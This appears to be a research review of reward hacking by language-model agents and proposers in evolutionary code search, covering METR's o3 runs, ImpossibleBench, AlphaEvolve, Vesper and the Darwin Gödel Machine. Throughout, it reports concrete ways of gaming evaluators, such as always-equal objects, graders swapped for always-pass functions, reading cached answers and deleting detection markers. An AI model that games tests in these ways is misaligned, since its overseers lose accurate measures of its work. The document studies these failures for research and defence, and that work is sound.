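Such a kernel could easily arise by accident. Language models often write kernels with bugs, and a kernel that stops early or skips part of its output would normally fail the correctness check. With this flaw in the evaluator, it could pass, and selection for speed would then favour the kernels that did the least work. The search might reach such a kernel gradually, since a kernel that skipped a tenth of the work would be slightly faster than one that did all of it.

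Import AI (2025), a newsletter, compared the exploit to a student marking their own homework. The comparison describes the result well but implies an intention that the evidence doesn't establish. Kowatek quotes Lucas Beyer, an OpenAI researcher, who instead blamed a subtle error in the code.

It is unclear whether the proposer had the evaluation code or its logs in the prompt, how early the exploit appeared, or whether the system's models wrote anything about it beforehand. The number of affected kernels isn't enough to tell, because the flaw may have been so easy to hit that many kernels hit it independently, or the search may have reused one successful kernel as an example for other tasks.

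Some commenters also claimed that certain kernels filled the whole output with one constant and passed because the evaluator tried only one set of inputs. This would be harder to do by accident, because the constant has to be correct. A proposer might work it out from the task description, copy it from a log, or find it by trial and error. The stored prompts and the first version of each exploit would help distinguish these explanations. Without them, the CUDA Engineer shows that selection can reward such exploits, but not how the proposer came to write them.

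*Reward Hacking in Self-Improving Code Agents* analyzes thousands of attempts by three frontier models to optimize GPU kernels and algorithms. It compares performance on the tasks available to the agent with performance on a separate set. A gap would reveal an exploit but wouldn't show whether the proposer had targeted the flaw.

### Loopholes in AlphaEvolve's mathematics

Georgiev and colleagues applied AlphaEvolve to 67 math problems and met several kinds of exploit. Some took advantage of conditions that the evaluators checked only at separate points, and others took advantage of setups that relied on unreliable answers from cheap language models. The mathematicians describe one case in more detail, from the first problem they tried.

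The problem concerns how much a function *f* overlaps with a shifted copy of itself. For a non-negative *f*, the quantity to maximise is

min over 0 ≤ *t* ≤ 1 of ∫*f*(*x*)*f*(*x* + *t*) d*x*, divided by (∫*f*(*x*) d*x*)².

Earlier work had proved that the best possible value lies between 0.37 and 0.411. The proposer wrote a formula for *f*, and the evaluator estimated the integrals numerically. The search always eventually reached a highly irregular function with an impossibly high score.

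Numerical integration estimates an area from the function's values at a limited number of points. Suppose the points are 0.01 apart and the function has a spike only 0.0001 wide at one of them. A simple method treats the spike as if it filled the whole interval, and counts a hundred times its true area. With many irregularities in the right places, such errors can add up to a large gain.

Selection can find these places without information about the integration method, because it rewards each small change that raises the estimate. This process would explain why the exploit always appeared, but only eventually.

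Replies from the language model were slow, so Georgiev and colleagues had the evaluator score thousands of simple transformations of each function as well as the function itself. If the best of these scores counted, every reply created thousands more opportunities for a chance error to raise the score.

Random mutation had already exploited a similar flaw in the 1990s. In the collection by Lehman, Clune and colleagues, Karl Sims describes trying to evolve swimming creatures in a simulator whose simple method for integrating motion became inaccurate at high speeds. Some creatures evolved to twitch small body parts very quickly, and the accumulated errors pushed them through the water unrealistically fast.

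Georgiev and colleagues would now restrict the search to step functions with a limited height and a fixed step width. This would remove the flaw, because an evaluator can compute the integrals of such functions exactly. The same restriction had worked well on several related problems. On another problem, they compared a fast evaluator that used floating-point numbers with a slower one that used exact fractions. They describe the fast one as leaky, so making an evaluator more accurate can slow the search.

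They don't say whether the proposer in the overlap problem could read the scoring code. They write that the function exploited the integration "in just the right way", which could mean that the proposer knew the integration method or that the search selected many small changes that improved the score. Selection is enough to explain the result, but this case doesn't rule out targeting.

For other problems, the paper reports what the proposer could see. In a classic puzzle about how far a stack of blocks can lean over the edge of a table, the prompt contained the scoring function, and the proposer referred to its variables by name. The code allowed each block to violate a balance condition by a tiny tolerance, so a program could have scored slightly higher by leaning the stack a little too far. The proposer noticed the tolerance but used it only to stay safely within another limit, not to gain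 the extra lean. This shows that a proposer can read a flaw in the code without exploiting it, but it is weak evidence about what the same model would do with a more valuable flaw, because the possible gain was negligible and the puzzle has a well-known solution.

For a problem about prime numbers, the proposer could not see the evaluator. It was told only that the score had something to do with number theory, shown the best function so far, and asked to guess the general form of the solution. It recognised the importance of the Möbius function, which equals 1 or −1 for products of distinct primes, depending on how many there are, and 0 for all other numbers above 1. The search reached a score of 0.938, below the best known value of about 0.993.

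This was a legitimate discovery, but a proposer might infer a flaw in the same way. Keeping the evaluator's source out of the prompt therefore doesn't prove that an exploit was accidental.

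## Does seeing the evaluator's code or tests lead to more exploits?

Seeing the evaluator's code or tests probably leads to more exploits, at least when the model is capable and the flaw is hard to guess. Most published comparisons support this, but nearly all of them also changed something else, such as the tasks, the tools or the wording of the prompt. Only a few took place inside an evolutionary search.

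### METR's two sets of tasks

The largest difference appears in METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking*, from June 2025. METR, a nonprofit that tests what AI systems can do, ran OpenAI's model o3 on HCAST, a set of mostly software tasks, and RE-Bench, a set of research engineering problems such as making code run faster. o3 reward-hacked in 0.7 percent of its HCAST runs and at least 30 percent of its RE-Bench runs, more than 43 times as often. On one RE-Bench task, it did so in every run.

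On the RE-Bench tasks, o3 could see the whole scoring function. METR suggests that this made the function easier to bypass and may also have primed the model to consider doing so. Selection can't explain the difference, because each run was a single agent's attempt with no archive, and METR also found many failed exploits.

METR names two other possible causes: the RE-Bench tasks are harder, and they used different scaffolding (the software that gives a model its tools). The scoring also differed. METR caps every HCAST score at 1, and many HCAST tasks are pass or fail, so an agent that has honestly solved one gains nothing from an exploit. On RE-Bench, as in a program search, an agent can usually still raise its score.

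METR also looked harder for exploits on RE-Bench. Its staff checked unusually high scores, then read every run in the three groups of tasks where they had found exploits. For HCAST, a monitoring model read the outputs and people reviewed only the runs it flagged. When METR tried both automatic filters on the same runs of another model, they found five exploits in total, of which the monitoring model caught four and the check for high scores caught three. For detection alone to explain a 43-fold gap, the monitoring model would have to miss about 98 percent of exploits on HCAST. Five cases are too few to measure its miss rate, but they make a rate that high unlikely.

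### Tests that contradict the task

A cleaner comparison keeps the tasks the same and changes only the model's access to the tests. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) does this with coding tasks from two existing benchmarks. It alters the tests to contradict the written specification, so any program that follows the specification fails. For example, one task asks how many numbers in a range are divisible by *k* and have as many even digits as odd ones. For the range 10 to 20 and *k* = 3, the answer is 2 (12 and 18), but the altered test requires 3.

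A "one-off" alteration changes one expected answer in this way. A "conflicting" alteration adds a second test that requires a different answer for the same input. The instructions tell the model to put the specification first, so any pass counts as an exploit. With full access to the tests, GPT-5 passed 76 percent of the one-off tasks and 54 percent of the conflicting tasks built from SWE-bench, a benchmark of repairs to real software projects.

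Zhong and colleagues then compared three kinds of access on the SWE-bench tasks. Models could read and edit the tests, read them without any edits counting towards the score, or not see them. Hiding the tests brought exploits close to zero, but the models also solved fewer of the original tasks. Read-only access restored performance on those tasks and prevented cheating by editing the tests. Models could still write code that recognised the exact test, or return an object that evaluates as equal to whatever the test compares it with.

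The three settings help separate the effect of reading the tests from the effect of editing them. Comparing full with read-only access shows the effect of permission to edit, which mattered most for some models. On the conflicting tasks, the Claude models and Qwen3-Coder edited the tests in more than 79 percent of their exploits, while GPT-5 and o3 used a wider range of methods. *RewardHackingAgents* (Atinafu and Cohen, 2026) found a similar effect with machine-learning agents, which tried to tamper with the evaluator in about half of their runs until the researchers locked it. Comparing read-only with hidden tests shows the effect of reading, and this is the comparison that bears on whether a proposer uses what it knows.

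The benchmark's design partly causes that second difference, however. To pass the altered counting test, a program has to return 3 for one particular input and correct answers for the others. A model that can't see the test would have to guess both the input and the wrong answer, so hiding the tests removes the information that most of these exploits require. In program search, a proposer can exploit many evaluator flaws without such information. For example, CacheCraft's proposer only had to drop a slice from one line of code for the evaluator to reward it.

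One of the tricks, an object that compares as equal to everything, can pass an equality test even if the programmer has never seen the expected value. If models wrote such objects from habit, hiding the tests would not have brought exploits so close to zero. Zhong and colleagues report that most of the remaining passes came from programs that tried to accommodate unexpected tests. Reading a contradictory test may therefore both reveal the wrong answer it expects and show the model that an honest program will fail, which gives the model a reason to look for an exploit. A proposer in a program search seldom has so strong a reason, because honest improvements usually raise its score.

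Repeated feedback had a smaller effect. Letting models submit several times, with feedback on failed tests, raised the average exploit rate on the conflicting SWE-bench tasks from 33 to 38 percent and the average rate of honest passes on the original tasks from 80 to 83 percent. These models could already read the tests, so the feedback gave them little new information. Zhong and colleagues suggest that models become more inclined to cheat after honest attempts fail.

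*ImpossibleBench* also partly tests METR's other explanations. Task difficulty looks less likely, because models exploited the altered versions of easy tasks more often than those of hard tasks. Scaffolding remains plausible, because a fuller set of tools led to more exploits on the SWE-bench tasks.

A model's instructions can affect its exploit rate as much as access to the evaluator's code or tests does. On conflicting tasks from LiveCodeBench, a benchmark of programming puzzles, a strict prompt told models to stop and report flawed tests. GPT-5's exploit rate was 92 percent under a loose prompt and 1 percent under the strict one, while o3's fell from over 85 percent to 33 percent. Comparisons between visible and hidden code are therefore hard to interpret if the prompts also differ.

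### Vesper's agents and OpenEvolve's single replies

Ishibashi and colleagues ran the same models as agents in Vesper and as single-reply proposers in OpenEvolve. Each run worked on the 26-circle problem and could use up to 40 million tokens. The table shows results from runs without an exploit filter, with two runs per setting. The ranges for Vesper cover settings with and without access to the database of past trials.

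| Harness | Model | Candidates per run | Tokens per candidate | Highest score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vesper | gpt-5.2-codex | 452–742 | 54,000–90,000 | Above 10¹⁰ |
| Vesper | gpt-5.1-codex-mini | 90–110 | 370,000–452,000 | 2.636 |
| OpenEvolve | gpt-5.2-codex | 1,510 | 26,500 | 2.541 |
| OpenEvolve | gpt-5.1-codex-mini | 1,487 | 26,900 | 2.481 |

Only the stronger model produced impossible scores, and only when it worked as an agent. In OpenEvolve, it wrote about 3,000 candidates over two runs, and none had an impossible score. If the evaluators were equally flawed, its rate of such exploits in OpenEvolve was probably below 1 in 1,000.

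In other Vesper runs, a second agent checked candidates for exploits, and those it rejected could not become parents. With gpt-5.2-codex as the proposer, the second agent flagged 7.8 percent of candidates when the proposer had no access to the database of past trials, and 16.6 percent when the proposer had access. (The paper's text gives 29 of 352 candidates, or 8.2 percent, without the database, which may be the figure for one of the two runs.) The database may have helped agents learn which tricks scored well, but two runs per setting are too few to show that it did.

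The detector flagged none of the smaller model's candidates. At a rate of 7.8 percent, about 29 of its roughly 376 candidates would have been exploits, so the sample size doesn't explain the zero. The smaller model had the same repository and tools, and it spent several times as many tokens on each candidate. Access to the evaluator was evidently not enough to make it exploit the flaw.

The detector runs on gpt-5.1-codex-mini, the smaller and weaker of the two models, so it may miss exploits that the stronger one writes. It may also flag valid programs, such as one that stores the coordinates of a good packing. Ishibashi and colleagues don't report having people check its verdicts. The finding of zero exploits for the smaller model does have some independent support, because its scores also stayed within the possible range in unfiltered runs.

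Nobody ran the detector on OpenEvolve's candidates, so the 7.8 and 16.6 percent figures can't be compared with a figure for OpenEvolve. The only measure the two harnesses share is the highest score, which reveals only gross exploits. Even Vesper's best accepted score is ambiguous. At 2.63599, it is slightly above the Packomania record of 2.635983085, which could be due to a new record, rounding, or circles that overlap within the evaluator's numerical tolerance.

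A missing overlap test can't explain a score above 10¹⁰, because the radii of circles that stay inside the square add up to at most 13. The evaluator might have accepted NaN positions or used a reported sum without checking it, or an agent might have edited the scoring code, which OpenEvolve's proposer wasn't allowed to do. Ishibashi and colleagues don't say whether the two harnesses used identical evaluator code.

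Reading the evaluator is only one of several differences between the harnesses, because Vesper's agents could also run it, retry after a failure and change any file in their workspace. The freedom to change files may matter by itself. *Let the Barbarians In* (2025), a study of AI-driven research on computer systems, reports more frequent and subtler reward hacking when models rewrote whole files than when they made limited edits. In one case, an undefined memory limit triggered an error, and the program bypassed the limit by catching the error and continuing. The comparison between Vesper and OpenEvolve is good evidence that a capable agent with broad access exploits evaluators more often, but it doesn't isolate the effect of reading the evaluator.

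### Comparisons inside an evolutionary search

*Darwin Godel Machine* (2025) reports that exploits were more frequent when agents could see the code that checked them, but it gives no numbers. The system evolves coding agents that rewrite their own code. In one experiment, the researchers wanted agents that no longer pretended to have used a tool. The harness added special markers to the log whenever an agent really used one, and the evaluator flagged a faked tool call if the same markers appeared in the model's ordinary text. The researchers hid this checking code from the agents during self-modification because of the exploits.

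Hiding the code did not prevent every exploit. After two modifications, one agent reached the perfect score of 2.0 by removing the markers from its log, so that the model had no markers to imitate and the evaluator had none to detect. Its instructions had told it not to change the markers, so it may have guessed their purpose. The edit may also have been innocent, since a comment in the code describes it as a switch from text markers to a structured format.

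Ai, Liu and colleagues (2026) report a controlled comparison in *Where Autonomy Belongs*. They tested their own system, EvoTrias, and a rival, CORAL, which they ran with one agent and with four. Each search evolved a program that removes noise from a signal, and the evaluator scored it on five fixed signals. In the exposed setting, the agents could read the evaluator's source, including the code that generates the five signals. In the protected setting, the prompt forbade this and the harness blocked attempts to open the files, but agents could still run the evaluator and see their scores.

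After each search, Ai and colleagues also scored the final program on two sets of signals that the evaluator had not used. The first set had 25 signals from the same five families. The second had 20 signals from ten families, with different kinds of noise and different settings. Each score in the table is the average of three runs.

| System | Evaluator's source | Five original signals | 25 similar signals | 20 different signals |
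|---|---|---|---|---|
| CORAL, one agent | Exposed | 0.793 | 0.750 | 0.705 |
| CORAL, one agent | Protected | 0.664 | 0.646 | 0.639 |
| CORAL, four agents | Exposed | 0.789 | 0.756 | 0.711 |
| CORAL, four agents | Protected | 0.708 | 0.716 | 0.731 |
| EvoTrias | Exposed | 0.803 | 0.745 | 0.721 |
| EvoTrias | Protected | 0.733 | 0.732 | 0.741 |
| Average gain from exposure | | 0.093 | 0.052 | 0.009 |

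Exposure raised scores on the evaluator's own signals in all three systems. On average, about half of the gain carried over to similar signals and a tenth to different ones. With four CORAL agents and with EvoTrias, the programs produced with exposure scored slightly lower on the different signals. If the designers wanted a filter that works on any signal, these programs scored higher because the tests covered too few kinds of signal, not because they were better filters.

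One of the exposed programs is among the clearest published examples of targeting in a program search. According to a comment in its code, its settings were tuned "against the grader's fixed seeds", the numbers that determine the random noise. The program sorts each signal into one of the evaluator's five families and applies a filter made for that family. According to another comment, all of the grader's signals have at least 500 samples. The program also copies the last input value to the end of its output, which forces the part of the score that measures lag to zero. It scored 0.809 on the original signals and 0.688 on the different ones. Its settings would have been different if the evaluator's source had contained other signals. Ai and colleagues chose this program as an illustration, so it doesn't show how common such programs were.

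A serious weakness of the comparison is that the exposed prompts pointed agents to the evaluator's source and encouraged them to read it, while the protected prompts forbade reading it. This encouragement may have caused part of the effect, since wording strongly changed GPT-5's behaviour in *ImpossibleBench*. It is realistic, however, because according to Ai and colleagues, CORAL and two other systems, AdaEvolve and EvoX, routinely direct their components to read the evaluator's source.

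The exposed source also revealed both the scoring formula and the test signals. Knowing the formula can help a proposer write a better filter, which may be why the single CORAL agent kept a gain of 0.066 on the new signals. But the same formula scored those signals, so the trick with the last value would earn points on them too, and part of the 0.066 may come from such tricks.

With only three runs per setting, the averages could vary a lot by chance. On the original signals, protected EvoTrias averaged 0.733 here and 0.760 in another experiment in the same paper that appears to use the same settings. That difference of 0.027 is larger than the loss of 0.020 on the different signals, so the loss could easily be noise. The gains on the original signals are less likely to be noise, because they range from 0.070 to 0.129 and occur in all three systems.

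Seeing the evaluator's source changed the score for packing 26 circles by less than 1 percent. The task description already contains the only test case, so the source had no hidden cases to reveal. But 1 percent of 2.635 is about 0.026, far more than AlphaEvolve's improvement on the previous record, so the change could still include gains from small exploits. Seeing the source also helps little if the evaluator is sound. *LLM Evolutionary Search Strategies Should be Compared by Tokens* (2026) used evaluators for five tasks and found that three of them accepted programs that skipped most of the work. The circle-packing evaluator checked its outputs and served as a control. In the worst search on another task, scheduling database transactions, the 69 highest-scoring programs all used the same exploit.

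Error messages are another source of information about the evaluator. *Harmony Harness* (2026), which evolves the software around coding agents, describes a search that ended in reward hacking when the proposer received the grader's raw error output. That search also used a looser acceptance rule, under which new candidates only had to pass no fewer functional tests. The paper attributes the failure to accepting candidates based on their scores on the same tasks the proposer was optimizing for. The raw error output may have contributed, but the comparison can't isolate its effect.

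### Access that proposers left unused

Some proposers received the location of the evaluator's file but didn't try to read the file. In *AgenticEvolve* (2026), language models evolved rules for tasks such as packing items into bins as they arrive. When a candidate failed, the model received the full error report, which included the location of the evaluator's file in 120 of 131 cases. A candidate could have tried to open that file and print its contents. The researchers audited 90 runs and 13 earlier attempts and found no program or analysis script that referred to the location or read a file outside its own temporary folder. None of the models' written reasoning mentioned the evaluator's file.

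Two of the proposers found another use for the error reports. One first tested whether it would receive the text of an error message. It then had its program simulate about 150 packing rules on sequences the proposer had made up and return the rankings in error messages. The other used an error message to return its program's internal counters. Both proposers made these programs fail on purpose, giving up the candidates' scores to get information. Neither used them to return any hidden test data. The proposers had learned how the harness behaved without reading its code, and used what they learned to improve their rules.

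The audit shows that a capable proposer doesn't automatically pursue every opening. It is weaker evidence about a proposer that already has the source in its prompt, which doesn't have to decide to look for it. A file location also doesn't indicate whether the evaluator has a flaw worth finding.

### An experiment that would settle the question

A decisive experiment would change only the source code in the prompt. Researchers could write two versions of the circle-packing evaluator, each with a different planted flaw. Version A might skip the overlap test between the first and last circles in the list, while Version B might let the last circle cross the top edge. Such arbitrary flaws don't appear in public evaluators, so a proposer could not have learned them in training and would have little reason to guess them.

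The prompt would contain the source code of A, the source code of B, or harmless code of about the same length. The search would run either A or B. Testing all six combinations would separate the effect of what the proposer reads from the effect of what selection rewards. The table shows this for three of them.

| Source in the prompt | Evaluator that runs | If the proposer targets flaws | If only chance and selection matter |
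|---|---|---|---|
| A | A | Exploits of A appear early | Exploits of A appear late, if at all |
| A | B | The proposer tries exploits of A, which fail | Exploits of B appear late, if at all |
| Harmless code | A | Exploits of A appear late, if at all | Exploits of A appear late, if at all |

The mismatched case in the middle row is the most informative because selection would remove exploits of A's flaw. If those exploits still appeared more often than with harmless code in the prompt, the proposer must have taken the idea from the source code it was shown.

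The prompts should neither encourage nor forbid using the source code. The proposer should not be allowed to run or edit the evaluator, because either would give it another way to find the flaw. Researchers could grant these permissions in later rounds and measure the effect of each. For a task with several test cases, such as the noisy signals, they should also show the scoring formula and the test cases separately.

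The version that needs the least compute compares single replies. If the proposer exploits the flaw in 1 reply out of 20 with the source and 1 out of 400 without it, 200 replies in each condition would contain about ten exploits with the source and most likely none or one without it. To count them, researchers would need a strict third evaluator that takes no part in the search and classifies each program by its output. Vesper's detector instead relies on a second language model's opinion. Researchers should also count failed attempts, because a buggy exploit is still evidence of what the proposer was trying to do.

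Running whole searches would show whether the effect persists under selection. At these rates, nearly every long run would contain the exploit whether or not the proposer saw the source code, so researchers should count the candidates up to and including the first exploit. That count would average about 20 with the source code and 400 without it.

Candidates in one search descend from each other, so the researchers would have to treat each run as a single observation. Every run with visible source would come before every run with hidden source by chance 1 time in 20 with three runs per setting, and 1 time in 252 with five.

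The experiment should include models of different ability, because only the stronger model produced impossible scores in Vesper. It should also include flaws that range from obvious to obscure. If a model does not exploit a flaw in the code it is shown during a search, the researchers could give it the same code in a separate conversation and ask it to find the flaw. If it succeeds, it has the ability to target the flaw and might do so with a different prompt. If it fails even when asked, it poses less risk for now, but the researchers could infer little about its successor.

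## Does the proposer reason its way to the flaw?

Some language models find flaws in an evaluator by reasoning, and a few have written down their plan to exploit them before carrying it out. The best evidence comes from agents that worked alone on a task and could see the scoring code. The evidence from evolutionary searches is weaker, and the case that looks most like sabotage has a simpler explanation.

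A proposer may be able to find a flaw when asked, notice it unasked while trying to improve a score, or exploit it after noticing it. These are three separate claims. Proof of the first is weak evidence for the third, just as an auditor's ability to list ways to steal from a bank is weak evidence that the auditor will steal.

Let *n* be the probability that a proposer notices a flaw while writing a candidate, and *a* the probability that it then tries to exploit the flaw. If its exploits always work, the share of candidates with a deliberate exploit is *n* × *a*. That share is 1 percent if the proposer notices the flaw half the time and tries to exploit it in 2 percent of those cases, or if it notices the flaw 2 percent of the time and tries to exploit it in half of those cases. The archives would look alike, but hiding the evaluator's source would mainly lower *n*, while a better prompt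 would mainly lower *a*.

### Finding flaws on request

Coding agents are very good at finding evaluator flaws when told to look for them. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?*, built BenchJack, which directs a coding agent to attack benchmarks, the sets of tasks developers use to compare AI systems. They ran it with Anthropic's Claude Code on ten popular benchmarks. The agent first maps where the evaluator handles files or output that a test-taker controls, then checks the code for eight common types of flaw. Finally, it writes an exploit and revises it to score as high as possible without solving any task.

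BenchJack reported 219 flaws, and its exploits achieved near-perfect scores on nine of the ten benchmarks. On SWE-bench Verified, the exploit needed only a nine-line file, which the testing tool loads automatically and which changes every test result to a pass.

Each exploit had to run through the benchmark's official entry point and use only the information and actions available to a model during a real evaluation. But finding the exploits was easier for the agent than it would be for such a model, because the agent had the benchmark's whole repository, tools that scan code for risky functions, and a list of flaw types Wang and colleagues had compiled from past incidents.

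The exploits also changed with the code, as the definition of targeting requires. A second agent patched each benchmark, and the original exploits almost entirely stopped working. BenchJack then examined the patched versions and tried again, and only four of the ten patches cut the share of exploitable tasks by more than half. Reading the code may not have been the only cause of the new exploits, since BenchJack could also run its exploits and revise the ones that failed.

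The audit tests whether an agent can find flaws when told to look for exploits. If it can, a proposer built on the same model could notice the same flaws during a search. The audit doesn't measure whether the agent would exploit flaws without being told to look for them. To measure that, researchers would give the same agent the same benchmarks and ask it only to solve the tasks. A failure to exploit a flaw is harder to interpret. Vesper's smaller model, for example, may have been unable to find the flaw or not inclined to use it.

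### Plans that name the grader

METR's transcripts show OpenAI's o3 using flaws that nobody had asked it to find. In one task, o3 had to write a fast program for a graphics processor, and the evaluator compared the program's output with a correct answer. o3's program searched the functions that had called it for the answer the evaluator had already computed, and returned that. It also disabled the synchronisation step that the evaluator needed to measure the real running time. In a code comment, o3 named the scorer and wrote that the program runs a real calculation only if it can't find the stored answer.

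This program checks whether it can access the evaluator's answer and behaves differently if it can't. An ordinary bug would not include such a check. Selection can't explain the check either, because o3 was working alone.

In a second example, o3 returned a tiny object instead of the result of a compute-intensive calculation. The object had the right shape and data type to pass the evaluator's first checks, and o3 had redefined equality so that any comparison with the object returned true. The accompanying explanation describes both features and their purpose.

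A third example resembles the three-part exploit that random editing is so unlikely to produce. o3 replaced the function that grades Rust programs with one that always reports success. The scoring script required an asynchronous function, one whose result the caller must wait for, but o3 first wrote an ordinary one. It then identified the mismatch and rewrote the replacement to fit. A model could recall the general trick from training, but this repair depended on details of the specific evaluator, whether o3 got them from the source code or from an error message.

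A model can write a plausible comment after it has settled on an edit, so it helps that METR also checked o3's chain of thought, the reasoning the model writes before its answer. METR built a classifier to detect reasoning about exploits, and OpenAI ran it on 2,752 of METR's earlier queries. OpenAI then shared the 15 highest-scoring cases and 10 random others. In the flagged cases, the reasoning closely matched the strategy o3 described in its output.

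This makes it less likely that o3 invented the explanations afterwards. But the classifier had selected cases with visible signs of such reasoning, so the check can't show how many exploits came without any. It also doesn't prove that the written reasoning caused the edit. The repair of the Rust function is stronger evidence that reasoning led to an edit, because the reasoning identified a specific fault and the next edit corrected it.

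### What the model admits, and what a warning changes

METR also asked o3 10 times whether its plan for the graphics-processor task followed the user's intention, and o3 answered "no" every time. It could evidently recognise that the user didn't want the exploit, which rules out one innocent explanation, that it had misunderstood the task. But the answers all concern one plan, and o3 could already see the plan when it gave them, so they don't show that it made the same judgement before it acted. On some other tasks, o3 reliably answered that its exploits were in line with the user's intentions.

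Other models are less forthcoming. The UK's AI Security Institute tested models on cybersecurity tasks and counted any prohibited or out-of-scope action towards the goal as cheating. According to Axios' *AI's alarming new skill* (2026), every model tried to cheat at least sometimes. Afterwards, the models often failed to admit it, and they described it as wrong less than half the time. METR points out that cheating may be harder to distinguish from legitimate work in cybersecurity tasks, because they already call for hacking and a model may treat an unconventional solution as part of the challenge. Still, a model's own later account is not a reliable test of whether it planned to cheat.

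To see whether o3 would stop exploiting the evaluator if the prompt made the intention clearer, METR added one of four statements to the prompt for one task, Optimize LLM Foundry. It ran each version 20 times and counted how often o3's first reply described a plan to exploit the evaluator. The counts below come from METR's percentages, as reproduced in *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026) by MIRI, a nonprofit that studies risks from advanced AI.

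| Statement added to the prompt | Runs with a plan to exploit, out of 20 |
|---|---|
| None | 16 |
| Use only methods the designer likely intended | 19 |
| Do not cheat | 16 |
| Do not reward hack | 14 |
| Researchers will use the result in medical research | 14 |

With 20 runs per version, differences of two or three runs could easily be due to chance. The request to use the intended methods probably didn't encourage exploits, and the ban on reward hacking may have had no effect. But the test is large enough to rule out a big effect. If the ban had cut o3's true rate to one third, the chance of seeing 14 or more plans in 20 runs would be less than 1 in 1,000.

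With the original prompt, o3 noticed a way to exploit the evaluator and planned to use it in 16 of 20 runs, without being asked to. It made these plans in its first reply, before receiving any score, so it had not found the flaw by trial and error on this task.

METR's warnings had little effect, but in *ImpossibleBench* a strict prompt cut o3's exploit rate by more than half. Unlike METR's warnings, which were only prohibitions, that prompt also gave the model the alternative of stopping and reporting the flawed test. The tasks differed too, so the comparison can't prove that the alternative caused the larger drop, but a prohibition alone is evidently a poor safeguard with this model.

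METR's human testers had a financial incentive to score highly, but METR knows of only one who exploited a task in the way the models did. Some of the testers could presumably have found the same flaws. They also had easier ways to cheat, such as starting the clock late, which METR saw on rare occasions.

### Training to reason, and time to reason

If a proposer finds flaws by reasoning, models that reason more should exploit them more often. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner, 2026) tested this by comparing models before and after reasoning training, and by varying how much the same model reasoned before it answered. "Specification gaming" is the paper's term for exploiting a flawed measure of success.

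Reasoning training uses reinforcement learning, mostly on mathematics and coding problems whose answers a program can check. The researchers tested four pairs of openly available models, each a model and a further-trained version of it. They used eight settings, three of them involving code or files. In one, a sales assistant can reach its quota only by recording an invalid sale. Another, much like *ImpossibleBench*, adds a test with a wrong expected answer to a coding problem.

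The exploit rate rose in all four pairs, by 32 to 170 percent. The smallest rise was in a pair whose first model had already learned from examples of other models' reasoning. On average, rates rose by 43 percent in the settings without code and by 301 percent in the coding settings.

Extra reasoning had a much weaker effect. All six models exploited the settings more often with high reasoning effort than with low, but the error bars overlapped for three of them. Every model also exploited at least one setting less often with more effort. The two Claude models had their highest exploit rates, or tied for them, with no reasoning.

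Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues expected reasoning to reduce exploits if they are impulsive, by giving the model a chance to reconsider, and to increase them if they are deliberate. The results suggest that both happen. Training had a large effect and reasoning time a small one, which makes it doubtful that deliberation in the moment is the main cause. Reinforcement learning on flawed coding tasks may instead have rewarded exploits until they became a habit. The researchers had no access to the training tasks of the leading commercial models and couldn't separate such a habit from a general change in how models reason.

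Part of the rise may also come from models becoming able to carry out an exploit. Before reasoning training, some models made too little progress in the more complicated settings to exploit them. The trained models wrote more often about features of the setting that made an exploit possible, but the earlier models may have detected the same features without writing about them.

Most of these settings measure whether a model acts on a flaw, not whether it can discover one. Some reveal the flaw in the prompt, such as a multiple-choice setting where the model is told which wrong answer will earn the most points. In the setting closest to reading an evaluator, the model has to complete several written tasks, one of which is in an empty file. Claude Sonnet 3.7 found the empty file, opened `reward.py`, the script that would check its work, and saw that the script tested only the format. It then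 made up a summary of an article that did not exist.

Here the model read the evaluator, found the gap and used it without being asked. The prompt partly led it to search for the gap, because it had already described the check as loose. The exploit also depended on the lack of an obvious alternative. When the researchers added a sentence telling models to skip any task they couldn't solve, the exploit rate in this setting fell below 3 percent for every model except Grok 4, whose rate fell to 7 percent.

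### The Darwin Gödel Machine's missing markers

*Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) provides a test case from an evolutionary search, in which an agent reached a perfect score by removing the markers that reveal made-up tool use. Zhang, Hu and colleagues call the edit "objective hacking", their term for reward hacking.

The evaluator ran each agent on three software tasks and averaged the scores. An agent earned up to one point per task if its log contained no invented tool use, and a second point if it used tools in every call to the language model.

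Two models shared the proposer's work. In the main experiments, OpenAI's o1 received the agent's code, a log of a failed task, the agent's attempted solution, the benchmark's private tests and the test results. It picked one improvement and described it as a software issue. The agent, running on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, then received this issue and edited its own code. Zhang and colleagues changed only the number of tasks and the scoring function for the tool-use experiment, so the idea of changing the log may have come from o1, from Claude, or from both.

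The researchers hid the checking code from the coding agent. It is less clear whether o1 could see it, because in the main experiments o1 received private tests that the agent did not. If o1 did see the checking code, it could have targeted the flaw and passed the idea to the agent in an innocent-looking issue.

The edit is the kind programmers often make to tidy up a log. The original code stored each tool's name, input and result under three markers, and a later line stored the model's response under a fourth. The new code stored the same information in a nested record with plain labels.

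The agent kept a complete record of real tool use and changed only the record's labels. Someone who only wanted to keep the detector from working could have deleted these lines or written false entries. A careful planner might also change only the labels, to avoid attention, but the edit can be explained without assuming such a plan.

The task also made edits to the log likely. Another agent reached 1.67 without an exploit, and its ancestors began by improving how the system recorded tool use, to better detect invented calls. Legitimate attempts therefore edited the same code. Any of them might have removed the markers by accident, and selection would have favoured the result.

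The proposer could have found the exploit by chance, even though the exploit took only two modifications from the original agent. The agent with the exploit is number 114 in a run of 150 iterations, so if the numbers follow the order of creation, more than a hundred other agents came before it. An edit with a 1 in 100 chance per agent would appear in about 78 percent of runs of this length.

Removing the markers was also risky, because the coding agent could not see how the evaluator decided whether an agent had used tools in every call. If the evaluator had counted markers to decide this, the agent would have lost its second point. Knowing the checking code could have let a planner avoid this risk, but a planner that was only guessing at the code would have had reason to leave the markers alone.

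The best argument that the agent planned the change is that it had been told not to touch the markers. It could tell from the instruction that they mattered, and it changed all four. Sakana AI's *The Darwin Gödel Machine*, published by the company that helped develop the system, reports that agents removed the markers "in some cases", so this may have happened more than once. But language models also break such rules for no apparent benefit, as when CacheCraft's proposer edited locked code and gained nothing. The best place to look for a plan would be the issue that o1 wrote before the agent changed the markers, and Zhang and colleagues promised to publish the system's full logs. On the published evidence, an ordinary rewrite followed by selection is enough to explain the result.

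The fabricated test logs that led to this experiment, which Sakana AI also counts as reward hacking, look even less like planning. The agent later read its own invented log and wrongly concluded that its code had passed the tests. A model that had faked the log to fool an evaluator probably would not have relied on it. Zhang and colleagues found that Claude tended to invent tool use when its input became very long, which suggests a malfunction.

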